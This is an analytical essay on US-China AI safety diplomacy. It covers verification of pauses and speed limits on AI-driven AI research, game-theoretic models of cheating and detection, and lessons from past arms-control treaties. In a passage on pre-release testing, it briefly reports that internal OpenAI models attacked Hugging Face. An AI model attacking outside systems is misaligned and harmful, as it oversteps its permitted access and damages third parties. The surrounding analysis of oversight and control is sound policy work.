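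The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and on controlling models. It thinks the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers might build the results into open-weight models that people everywhere use. It also claims that better alignment gives no lasting competitive advantage, which is harder to accept, since customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they ask.

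The risk of an exchange depends largely on how detailed it is. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that they test whether a model can help with virus experiments, at what stage they test it, and what result would delay a release. That would tell Chinese officials a lot about good practice and almost nothing about virology. Handing over the test questions and their answers would reveal much more about virology. Where technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would likewise shift the conversation to general approaches.

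Even a general conversation provides some transparency. Sheehan argues that officials who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none, and that experts can usually tell in a long discussion whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. This is much weaker than verification, because a government can understand a danger and still ignore it.

### Geneva and the pledges on human control

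The May 2024 talks in Geneva produced no joint statement and no date for a second meeting. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Even American accounts disagree about the subject of the meeting. McGuire remembers an attempt to discuss shared risks. In their Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the meeting focused on military applications.

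MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats for the turn to politics and trade. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the two governments also disagreed about what belonged in a discussion of AI risk. American officials wanted to keep out export controls, which were among China's main grievances.

The disagreement continues. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a statement of Chinese conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. It also raised the possibility of joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

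Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither side made its promise depend on the other's. Each thought the restraint was wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The pledge easily passes the test, because if China secretly let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, the United States would be in danger but would gain nothing by doing the same. The pledge covers only the final decision, so an AI system may still interpret radar data or recommend targets, which shapes what the human sees.

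The understanding of November 2026 covers much more, but it is hard to say how much, because Bessent described it in two ways in one interview, reported by The Straits Times. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would cover a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, where waiting for a person could sink the ship. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would cover only decisions to begin large operations, which commanders normally make over hours or days.

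According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting includes either version. Neither government has defined "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds is in some sense involved. Outsiders would also find it very hard to prove a violation, because an operation looks much the same whether a person or a program started it.

How much a country would lose by complying alone depends on which version applies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. If American forces had to consult a human about everything and Chinese forces did not, the delay could lead to deaths and perhaps lost battles. Under the narrower version, the United States would lose very little. A written agreement should therefore specify which decisions it covers and exclude defences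 that have to react in seconds.

### Amodei's ladder of restraints

Amodei's September essay lists four levels of global coordination: bioweapons, release tests, a speed limit and a pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would start with narrow agreements and regards a full pause as unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. Amodei runs a company that would have to obey these rules and would also benefit if they held back its competitors. His list is still a useful example because each level requires more restraint than the one before.

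At the lowest level, both countries would ban AI assistance for biological weapons. Leading American developers already try to block such help, so an agreement would require little more of them. Models would refuse some biologists' legitimate questions. China would face a harder choice because so many of its models are open-weight, with safeguards that users can remove. An effective ban might therefore mean keeping the weights of the most capable models private, or training them without dangerous knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China on open models, which Beijing would see as an attack on its competitiveness. The United States would give up little under the ban, partly because Chinese companies would have to change more.

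The second level is a requirement to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Both governments already do something similar. China has mandatory tests, and the Center for American Progress says that the Trump administration has created what amounts to a secret licensing system. The United States would give up little in an agreement that only confirmed these practices. But testing before release can be too late. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still internal, so a test on the day of publication would not have prevented the attack. To deal with loss of control, the two governments would have to require tests before a company lets a model work inside its own systems.

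Declaring training runs would be a natural next step, although it is not one of Amodei's levels. Each government would tell the other before one of its companies started a run above an agreed number of FLOP. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Declarations don't limit training, so a country that declared its runs honestly while the other hid its own would lose only some privacy about its plans. The main value of declarations would come later, because inspectors who found a large undeclared run would have evidence of a violation even if the run was permitted. But without a way to find undeclared runs, each side would mostly learn what the other didn't mind revealing.

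### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The next level concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of creating their successors. This was also the subject of the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed and which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Building the tools would not commit anyone to using them, so the signatories are asking for less than the immediate slowdown that critics sometimes attribute to them.

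IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research. It cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. The evidence that this automation is already speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic has measured a faster trend since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI had measured no recent acceleration. A speed limit would therefore guard against a danger that many experts expect but nobody has yet clearly measured.

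In the September essay, Amodei offered SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles in the 1970s, as a model. Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

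Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supported American legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, summarises the details. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier do research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

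A waiting period partly answers Sinha's objection because it requires checking two dates rather than measuring a rate. An inspector with access to the company's records could check when the company finished training the model and when the model began doing research. Satellites could not show either date, so the rule would still depend on inspection more than a cap on missiles did.

In December, Raschka put the American lead over China at 93 days, so one wait of 90 days would use up almost all of it if China ignored the rule and the wait delayed the next American model by its full length. Epoch AI's average of seven months would allow for two such waits. These are upper limits on the loss, since researchers could keep working during the wait with the help of older models. But the United States could still lose its lead over several generations of models under a one-sided rule, which is why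 Amodei opposes slowing down while China is free to continue.

IFP suggests a more flexible form of pacing. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, and only then, they would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. A country that complied alone would lose nothing until that moment, and even afterwards the chips would still earn money. But setting the threshold would be difficult, and two rivals would have to agree on when a company had crossed it.

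### A pause, with or without China

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Bessent put the objection more bluntly in September, when he said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress).

Some researchers would pause anyway. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead could last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he therefore wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would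 resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The plan addresses the one-way argument by making a continued US pause depend on what China does, but the United States would still make the first concession. On current estimates, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the loss would be smaller, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on and would slow down too. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, but that dependence is disputed.

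The boldest proposals do not claim to protect the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, openly accepts losing it as a worthwhile sacrifice. People who consider superintelligence that dangerous will not find the one-way argument decisive, because they believe superintelligence would harm even the country that built it first. For everyone else, a pause needs better verification than any other measure on the list.

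### Whether talks drift into commitments

Supporters of dialogue disagree about how much of this belongs in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the least, would have technical experts meet regularly to share what they know about a short list of risks, without bargaining or seeking a treaty or even shared norms. Export controls, open-model policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Sheehan calls his similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. If Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety for chips, he would walk away from the talks.

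IFP also wants to use the dialogue to prepare for limits that neither side has accepted. The two countries would write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and prepare verification measures, while the United States extended its lead through tighter export controls. The Center for American Progress goes furthest and would put pacing on the agenda. Besides the red phone and open safety research, it asks for a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing and a joint statement by the two presidents about loss of control. The September summit produced the phone line, at least on paper, and a date for more talks. Neither the White House's sentences on the dialogue nor Xinhua's report mentions pacing.

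Opponents can reply that modest talks usually expand, and the proposals offer some support for this. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that the agenda might eventually include red lines and restrictions on releases, once the two sides trust each other more. The Center for American Progress wants the definition of a security threat to cover dangers that would require steps to control the pace of frontier AI development. Two governments that signed such a definition would be making a conditional promise to slow down, even if they called it a discussion. Within two months of agreeing to exchange views, Trump and Xi had reached an unwritten understanding about military operations.

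There is also evidence against drift. Geneva led to no limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for wanting the talks to aim at some constraints on both countries' AI, but even McGuire said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. Before that summit, Trump announced that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", in a post quoted by Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

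Informal understandings need no such vote, so they are the most likely to drift. American officials might gradually treat a vague promise as a rule while China kept its own interpretation. The two governments could guard against this by writing down what each step requires and what it leaves open, which they have not done for the November understanding. Refusing an incident channel because it might lead to a pause would mean giving up a protection that requires little in order to avoid a decision that a later government could still reject.

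Brookings and Carnegie propose keeping the talks parallel. This is the surest protection against drift, because neither country does anything it would not have done alone. For the same reason, parallel talks cannot produce a speed limit or a pause, which each side would accept only if it believed the other was complying too.

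## Working out who gains if both comply and if one cheats

A country can gain from an agreement that its rival might break. Whether it does depends on how much both would gain from restraint, how much one side could take by cheating, and how likely the cheat is to get away with it. A small calculation can compare these factors. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

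Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs. Give the United States a score of 0 if there is no deal and +10 if both countries comply. If China cheats and the United States finds out in time to respond, it has wasted a few months and scores −5. If it finds out too late, it scores −40. Let q be the chance that China cheats and p the chance of timely detection if it does. On average, the deal is worth

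value = 10(1 − q) − q[40(1 − p) + 5p]

The first term is the gain from a compliant China, and the second is the expected loss from a cheating one. At q = 0.5 the value comes to 17.5p − 15, so the deal beats no deal only if p is above about 0.86. Other views of China lead to very different requirements:

| Chance that China cheats (q) | Timely detection needed for the deal to beat no deal (p) |
|---|---|
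| Below 0.2 | None |
| 0.3 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.4 | Above 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.86 |
| 0.6 | Above 0.95 |
| 0.67 or more | No level is enough |

Someone who is sure that China will cheat should reject this deal however good the monitoring is, because even perfect detection leaves a loss of 5. If they thought cheating unlikely, they could accept it with no monitoring. Two people could therefore agree about what inspectors can detect and still disagree about the deal, because they differ on how likely China is to cheat.

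### What China would choose

The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but China would decide whether to cheat, and its decision should depend on p. Suppose China scores 10 for complying, 30 for cheating undetected, and −20 for cheating if the United States catches it in time and responds. China's average score from cheating is then 30(1 − p) − 20p, which is more than 10 only if p is below 0.4.

This greatly changes the deal's value. At p = 0.5, a Chinese government with these payoffs would comply, and the deal would be worth the full 10. A critic who assumes an even chance of cheating would instead value it at about −6 and reject it. At p = 0.3, the same government would certainly cheat, and the deal would be worth about −30.

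Unequal transparency matters when it leaves the probability of detection, p, too low to deter one side from cheating. Suppose China would detect American cheating 95% of the time, because American employees talk, while the United States would detect Chinese cheating only 50% of the time. If a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter either country, both comply. If the United States' chance of detecting Chinese cheating drops to 30%, China cheats, the United States does not, and the one-way argument is correct. Critics therefore have to show that American detection is too unlikely to deter China, not just that China is harder to watch.

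Deterrence also depends on China's own estimate of p, the chance that cheating would be detected. A secret American ability to spot hidden training runs would help the United States respond, but it would not deter a Chinese government that did not know about it.

### How fragile the threshold is

The level of detection that deters follows from China's three scores:

threshold = (undetected cheating − compliance) / (undetected cheating − detected cheating)

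Nobody knows these scores, and modest changes to them move the threshold a long way.

| China's payoffs | China cheats if p is below |
|---|---|
| As above (compliance 10, undetected 30, detected −20) | 0.40 |
| Undetected cheating worth 60 | 0.63 |
| Undetected cheating worth 100 | 0.75 |
| Detected cheating costs nothing (0) | 0.67 |
| Compliance worth only 2 | 0.56 |
| Compliance worth 20 | 0.20 |
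| Undetected 60, detected 0, compliance 2 | 0.97 |

The last row roughly matches the view of Dodge and Hochberg, who assume that cheating brings a large gain and no real penalty, and that the Chinese government sees little value in restraint. On those assumptions, almost no monitoring system would be good enough. The row with compliance at 20 describes a China that seriously fears losing control of AI, in which case even poor monitoring would be enough.

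A cautious government can allow for uncertainty about how much China values undetected cheating. Suppose p is 0.5 and there is a 20% chance that Beijing values it at 60, in which case it would cheat. The deal is then worth 3.5 to the United States. It stops being worthwhile if the chance that Beijing values cheating that highly rises above about 31%.

Negotiators can influence some of these scores through the terms they choose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. The smaller the increase, the more stable the agreement. A limit that a cheating country could exceed only slowly would make an agreement more stable by this measure.

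### Deterring a violation and stopping one

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does a similar calculation in a model of AI progress, also with invented scores. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and is caught in time also scores 1.0. The threshold formula gives 0.7/2.2, so about a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

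With a 32% chance of detection, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works in the model because governments calculate correctly and care only about the average outcome. A leader who underestimated the risk, or who liked to gamble, might try anyway and would probably succeed. To cut the chance of success to 10%, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either would pay for in Gan's example.

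Cheating would also become harder to detect in time the longer the pause lasted. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months. A secret Chinese programme would need 12 months to reach the frozen American frontier if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. With the same amount of monitoring, the chance of timely detection would fall from 32% to about 17% over those two years, although the lead in capability would look the same as on the first day.

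The two governments could monitor more closely as the time shrank. In the example, after about 19 months, this monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving its cost extends the limit to about 32 months. The payoffs and costs are made up, so the exact dates mean little, but the same process would affect any pause that allowed chips to accumulate. Limiting the growth of chip stocks as well would slow it down.

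### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Without detection, the Chinese scores in the example describe one side of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither cheated than that both did. Detection above the threshold turns this into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Each player then needs only enough confidence that the other will comply.

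Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma from the start. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they reason, the other nuclear powers might attack before the project was finished. It would also be terrible to lose control of a system that could defeat any army, and whoever controlled it at home could override the courts and the voters. Even a country that expected to win would face these dangers, so it would rather hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same.

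In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints this last pair in the opposite order, but only this order fits their text.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. They conclude that verification can be far from perfect, but this depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one in two.

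Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, work out where one game becomes the other. Let A be the value of arriving first, B the value of arriving second, x the chance that a careful country still arrives first when its rival accelerates, and c the cost that both bear if anyone accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

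(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. If arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 40 and the careful country has a 20% chance, the left side is 18. Governments that put the shared danger above 18 could sustain an agreement, and governments that put it lower would race.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler version. If a country values winning at W and catastrophe at −D, it prefers a mutual pause to building alone once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if the country considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it considers catastrophe as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader who hoped AI would greatly extend human life might value success very highly.

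Both conditions concern AI that endangers whoever builds it. The argument is much weaker for a training run slightly larger than today's, which would give its owner commercial and military benefits while posing little risk to that owner. A limit on such runs could be a prisoner's dilemma now and become a trust dilemma as models grow more dangerous.

Some models rule out cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a country cares about its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and finds that any country which slows down alone loses. That result is unsurprising, because the formula leaves out catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) poses a more serious challenge, since in its model countries race however large the catastrophe. This makes sense if a government is convinced that its rival will build the system regardless. It then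 faces the same disaster whether or not it races, so the size of the disaster cannot change its decision. An agreement is meant to change that government's belief about what its rival will do.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more transparency can be harmful, using the model that started this line of research. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, which is how many precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

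Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill and corner-cutting matter equally in the race between them. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. The chance is higher with full knowledge because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Halving the hostility between the teams lowers the chance to zero without that knowledge and to 42% with it.

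By contrast, in Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, hidden capabilities make it harder for two competitors to sustain a slower pace. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to keep, so news that a rival is close can only speed up the race. Under an agreement, each side needs some way to know that the other is not pulling ahead. Inspectors should therefore look for evidence of compliance, and have less reason to report how good the other side's models are.

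### A model of a moratorium

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let it be far worse than any defeat and ask when two countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. The model has four variables:

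- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in things like compute and research. Zero means that the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both countries. A value of 3 means that it is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, describes how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take. A high value makes the result of the race harder to predict from the gap.

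Each country either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. The figure is a judgement based on a wide range of opinions, and other values would be just as defensible.

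If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each country, where R is its rival's chance of winning when both do the same:

pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

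Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, they both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Take a winner-takes-all race with Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. The leader's chance of winning is 73%, the follower's is 27%, and B is 1.5. The thresholds come out as follows:

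| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | C of at least 0.39 | C of at least 4.31 |
| Follower | C of at least 2.79 | C of at least 13.42 |

If C is below 2.79, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. If C is between 2.79 and 4.31, each country pauses if it expects the other to, a situation called Trust. If C is above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower prefers to pause too, a situation called Safe Harmony.

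The follower has the weaker reason to pause. At C = 3 it scores 0.27 if both pause and 0.25 if it races alone, so a slightly lower fear of catastrophe would lead it to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushed human players towards unsafe development.

Changing only the size of the lead produces quite different worlds:

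| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

At C = 3, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the countries from Trust to Subversion. The leader is then far enough ahead to be careful, while the follower has little to gain from a pause that would keep it behind. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha called Amodei's pacing essay a Subversion document, because Amodei asks America to slow down and relies on export controls to hold China back. Sinha notes that in the model Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply shrinks. The formulas support this, since a wider gap raises the follower's threshold. But a wider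 gap also reduces the damage if the follower does race, because its chance of beating a pausing leader falls from 62% at Δ = 0.1 to 38% at Δ = 0.2.

Sinha also points to how leaders talk. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he in effect sets W to 1. At Δ = 0.1, lowering W to 0.7 would cut the fear the follower needs from 2.79 to 1.65.

The model's biggest omission is verification, which Roussel and colleagues mention in a footnote as a separate practical obstacle. The model treats a country that signs and then cheats the same as one that openly refuses to pause. It has no p, no timely detection and no chance for the other country to change course, because both countries choose only once. It can therefore show that two governments would want a moratorium, but not that they could safely rely on one.

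The model also makes pausing look attractive, because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still wins safely and the delay has no downside. It assumes that both are equally afraid of losing control, although one government might be much less worried than the other. Δ has no equivalent in months, so nobody can look up the current American lead in the table.

### Who gains from a slowdown

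In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause leaves each country's chance of winning unchanged, but critics expect it to help China. The equations in Gan's paper can be used to test this, because they split the follower's progress into its own research and what it copies from the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that China is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if America stopped. These figures imply that copying supplies about 81% of China's initial progress. If Chinese developers do more of the work themselves, as several of them say, they would catch up sooner.

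A freeze at present levels preserves the American lead if China also stops copying. If China stopped its own research but kept absorbing American methods, it would close half the gap in about six and a half months. To preserve the lead, a freeze must therefore cover distillation and stolen methods as well as large training runs.

Suppose both countries slow their research to half speed. If China relied only on its own research, the gap in capability would stay the same but China would take twice as long to cross it, so a six-month American lead would become a 12-month one. If China mainly copied the US, and kept copying at the usual rate, the gap in capability would shrink by about half while the lag in months stayed roughly constant. China would not catch up in either case.

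A shared ceiling is much worse for the leader, as the critics argue. On Gan's assumptions, China would draw level about a year after the United States reached the ceiling. Once the two are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating side ahead. In Gan's example, such an agreement can work only if a country needs a lead of at least seven months to use it decisively. If it needs 12 months, the agreement remains workable for about a year.

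*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that chips companies install during a pause are available when it ends, so a developer can then move through the next stages faster than before. The United States has far more compute than China and would probably gain more from this surge, though a pause is also meant to avoid such sudden progress.

The critics' premise is weaker than it sounds, even if the United States slows alone. The newsletter essay *America First* points out that the case for coordinating with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake. In Gan's model, China cannot overtake as long as American progress is at least as fast as the progress China makes through its own research, which is about 13% of the American pace at the same level of capability. The United States could therefore slow down a great deal before China could overtake it, but the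 13% figure depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much China copies.

### When a short lead would be decisive

A lead of a few months usually matters little if the other side can respond. In one of Gan's simulations, China breaks a three-year pause on the first day, while the United States complies until the end. China overtakes the frozen American models but then has no more advanced models to copy. The United States restarts with more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the goal is to build such AI first, China's violation fails even without a response.

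The result would be different if China could use its temporary lead to stop the United States from recovering. If a secret model could hack well enough to disable American data centres, or to find the submarines and mobile launchers that would let the United States retaliate after a nuclear attack, four months might be enough to make the lead permanent. Katzke and Futerman say this would require a sudden jump in capability, since otherwise rivals keep pace or intervene, and a system able to overcome nuclear deterrence.

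Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review doubts about the second condition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But they warn that fear of a decisive lead could make governments quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded.

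If a decisive lead were at stake in the opening example, the American loss from undetected cheating might rise from 40 to 400, and China's gain from 30 to 300. China would then cheat unless p was above 0.91. Even with p at 0.9, the United States should sign only if it put the chance of cheating below 18%.

But if a short lead is that dangerous, so is having no agreement. Suppose an open race gives each country a one-in-four chance of losing. No deal then scores −100 instead of 0, and detected cheating, which restarts the race, scores 100 lower than before. With p at 0.9, the United States should now sign even if it thinks China is 75% likely to cheat. The level of detection needed to deter China falls from 0.91 to 0.69, because getting caught would put China back in a race it might lose.

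## Checking the record of earlier agreements

No AI agreement has existed long enough to show how likely China is to cheat or how soon the United States would notice, so critics and supporters both argue from older treaties. Critics rely mainly on the Treaty of Versailles, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. They pay much less attention to the treaties under which American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy missiles and later counted Russian warheads.

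### Two treaties between the wars

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927. The German army hid weapons from them and secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, which gave Hitler experienced officers to build on when he announced an air force and conscription in 1935. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the democracies did not arm themselves enough even after Hitler was open about his aims, so more transparency would probably not have helped.

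Versailles also fits the one-way argument poorly, because Germany was already violating the treaty before 1933, when it was a democracy with a free press. German journalists exposed some of the violations, and a court jailed one of the journalists, Carl von Ossietzky, for doing so. This supports the critics' view that open countries find it hard to keep secrets, but not that they keep their treaties. Germany had a strong motive to cheat because the victors had imposed the terms.

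The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could have three tons for every five that the United States or Britain had. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Japan secretly built some cruisers above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, but its main break with the system was its open and legal withdrawal. It gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

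By then the other navies had spent years designing ships to suit the limits. That did hurt the Americans, as R Street argues, but the treaty was not their only constraint. In 1934 the US Navy was still below its limits in several types of ship, and Congress voted that year to build up to them. Openly leaving an agreement would probably also do less harm in AI than it did at sea. A company that had kept its chips and staff could resume a suspended training run within days, whereas a navy needs years to replace a fleet.

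### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. Its members have promised since 1987 to exchange information every year, but not all do, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

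This is the critics' strongest example. R Street says the Soviet Union began a secret programme immediately after signing and built it into one of the largest in history. R Street exaggerates when it says that the complying countries "never saw the defection coming". The American government formally reported Soviet violations to Congress in January 1984, eight years before Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed. American officials had suspicions but no right to enter the laboratories to settle the matter.

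Exposure did not end the programme either. The U.S. Department of State judges that Russia took it over, still maintains biological weapons in violation of the convention, and was renovating a former Soviet virology centre in 2024. American and Russian officials did not discuss the violation that year.

It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty took away little that Washington wanted to keep. The Soviet Union never used its weapons against the United States, which could have retaliated with nuclear ones. A secretly trained AI model would be more useful to a cheat, because its owner could use it every day for research, hacking or business without revealing where the results came from.

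### Missiles and warheads that inspectors counted

The United States had long demanded on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union finally accepted it in 1987 in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, destroying 2,692 in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union, the more secretive of the two, had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Federation of American Scientists records that American inspectors observed each Soviet elimination.

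The reference article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports more than 230 inspections in the first year. Americans also permanently monitored Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled some of the banned missiles. This does not fit the claim that an agreement with a closed state restrains only the open one.

The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned. American intelligence dated the first tests to 2008. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* notes that the United States raised concerns from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors could visit only the sites listed under the treaty and might have missed the missile anyway, so the record does not show that Russia cheated because inspections had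 ended.

The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons. The first, signed in 1991, allowed each country 6,000 warheads. A 2002 treaty lowered the limit to 2,200, and New START, signed in 2010, lowered it to 1,550. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the 2010 treaty worked. Each country told the other how many warheads it had placed on each missile. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained visible. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites could follow it.

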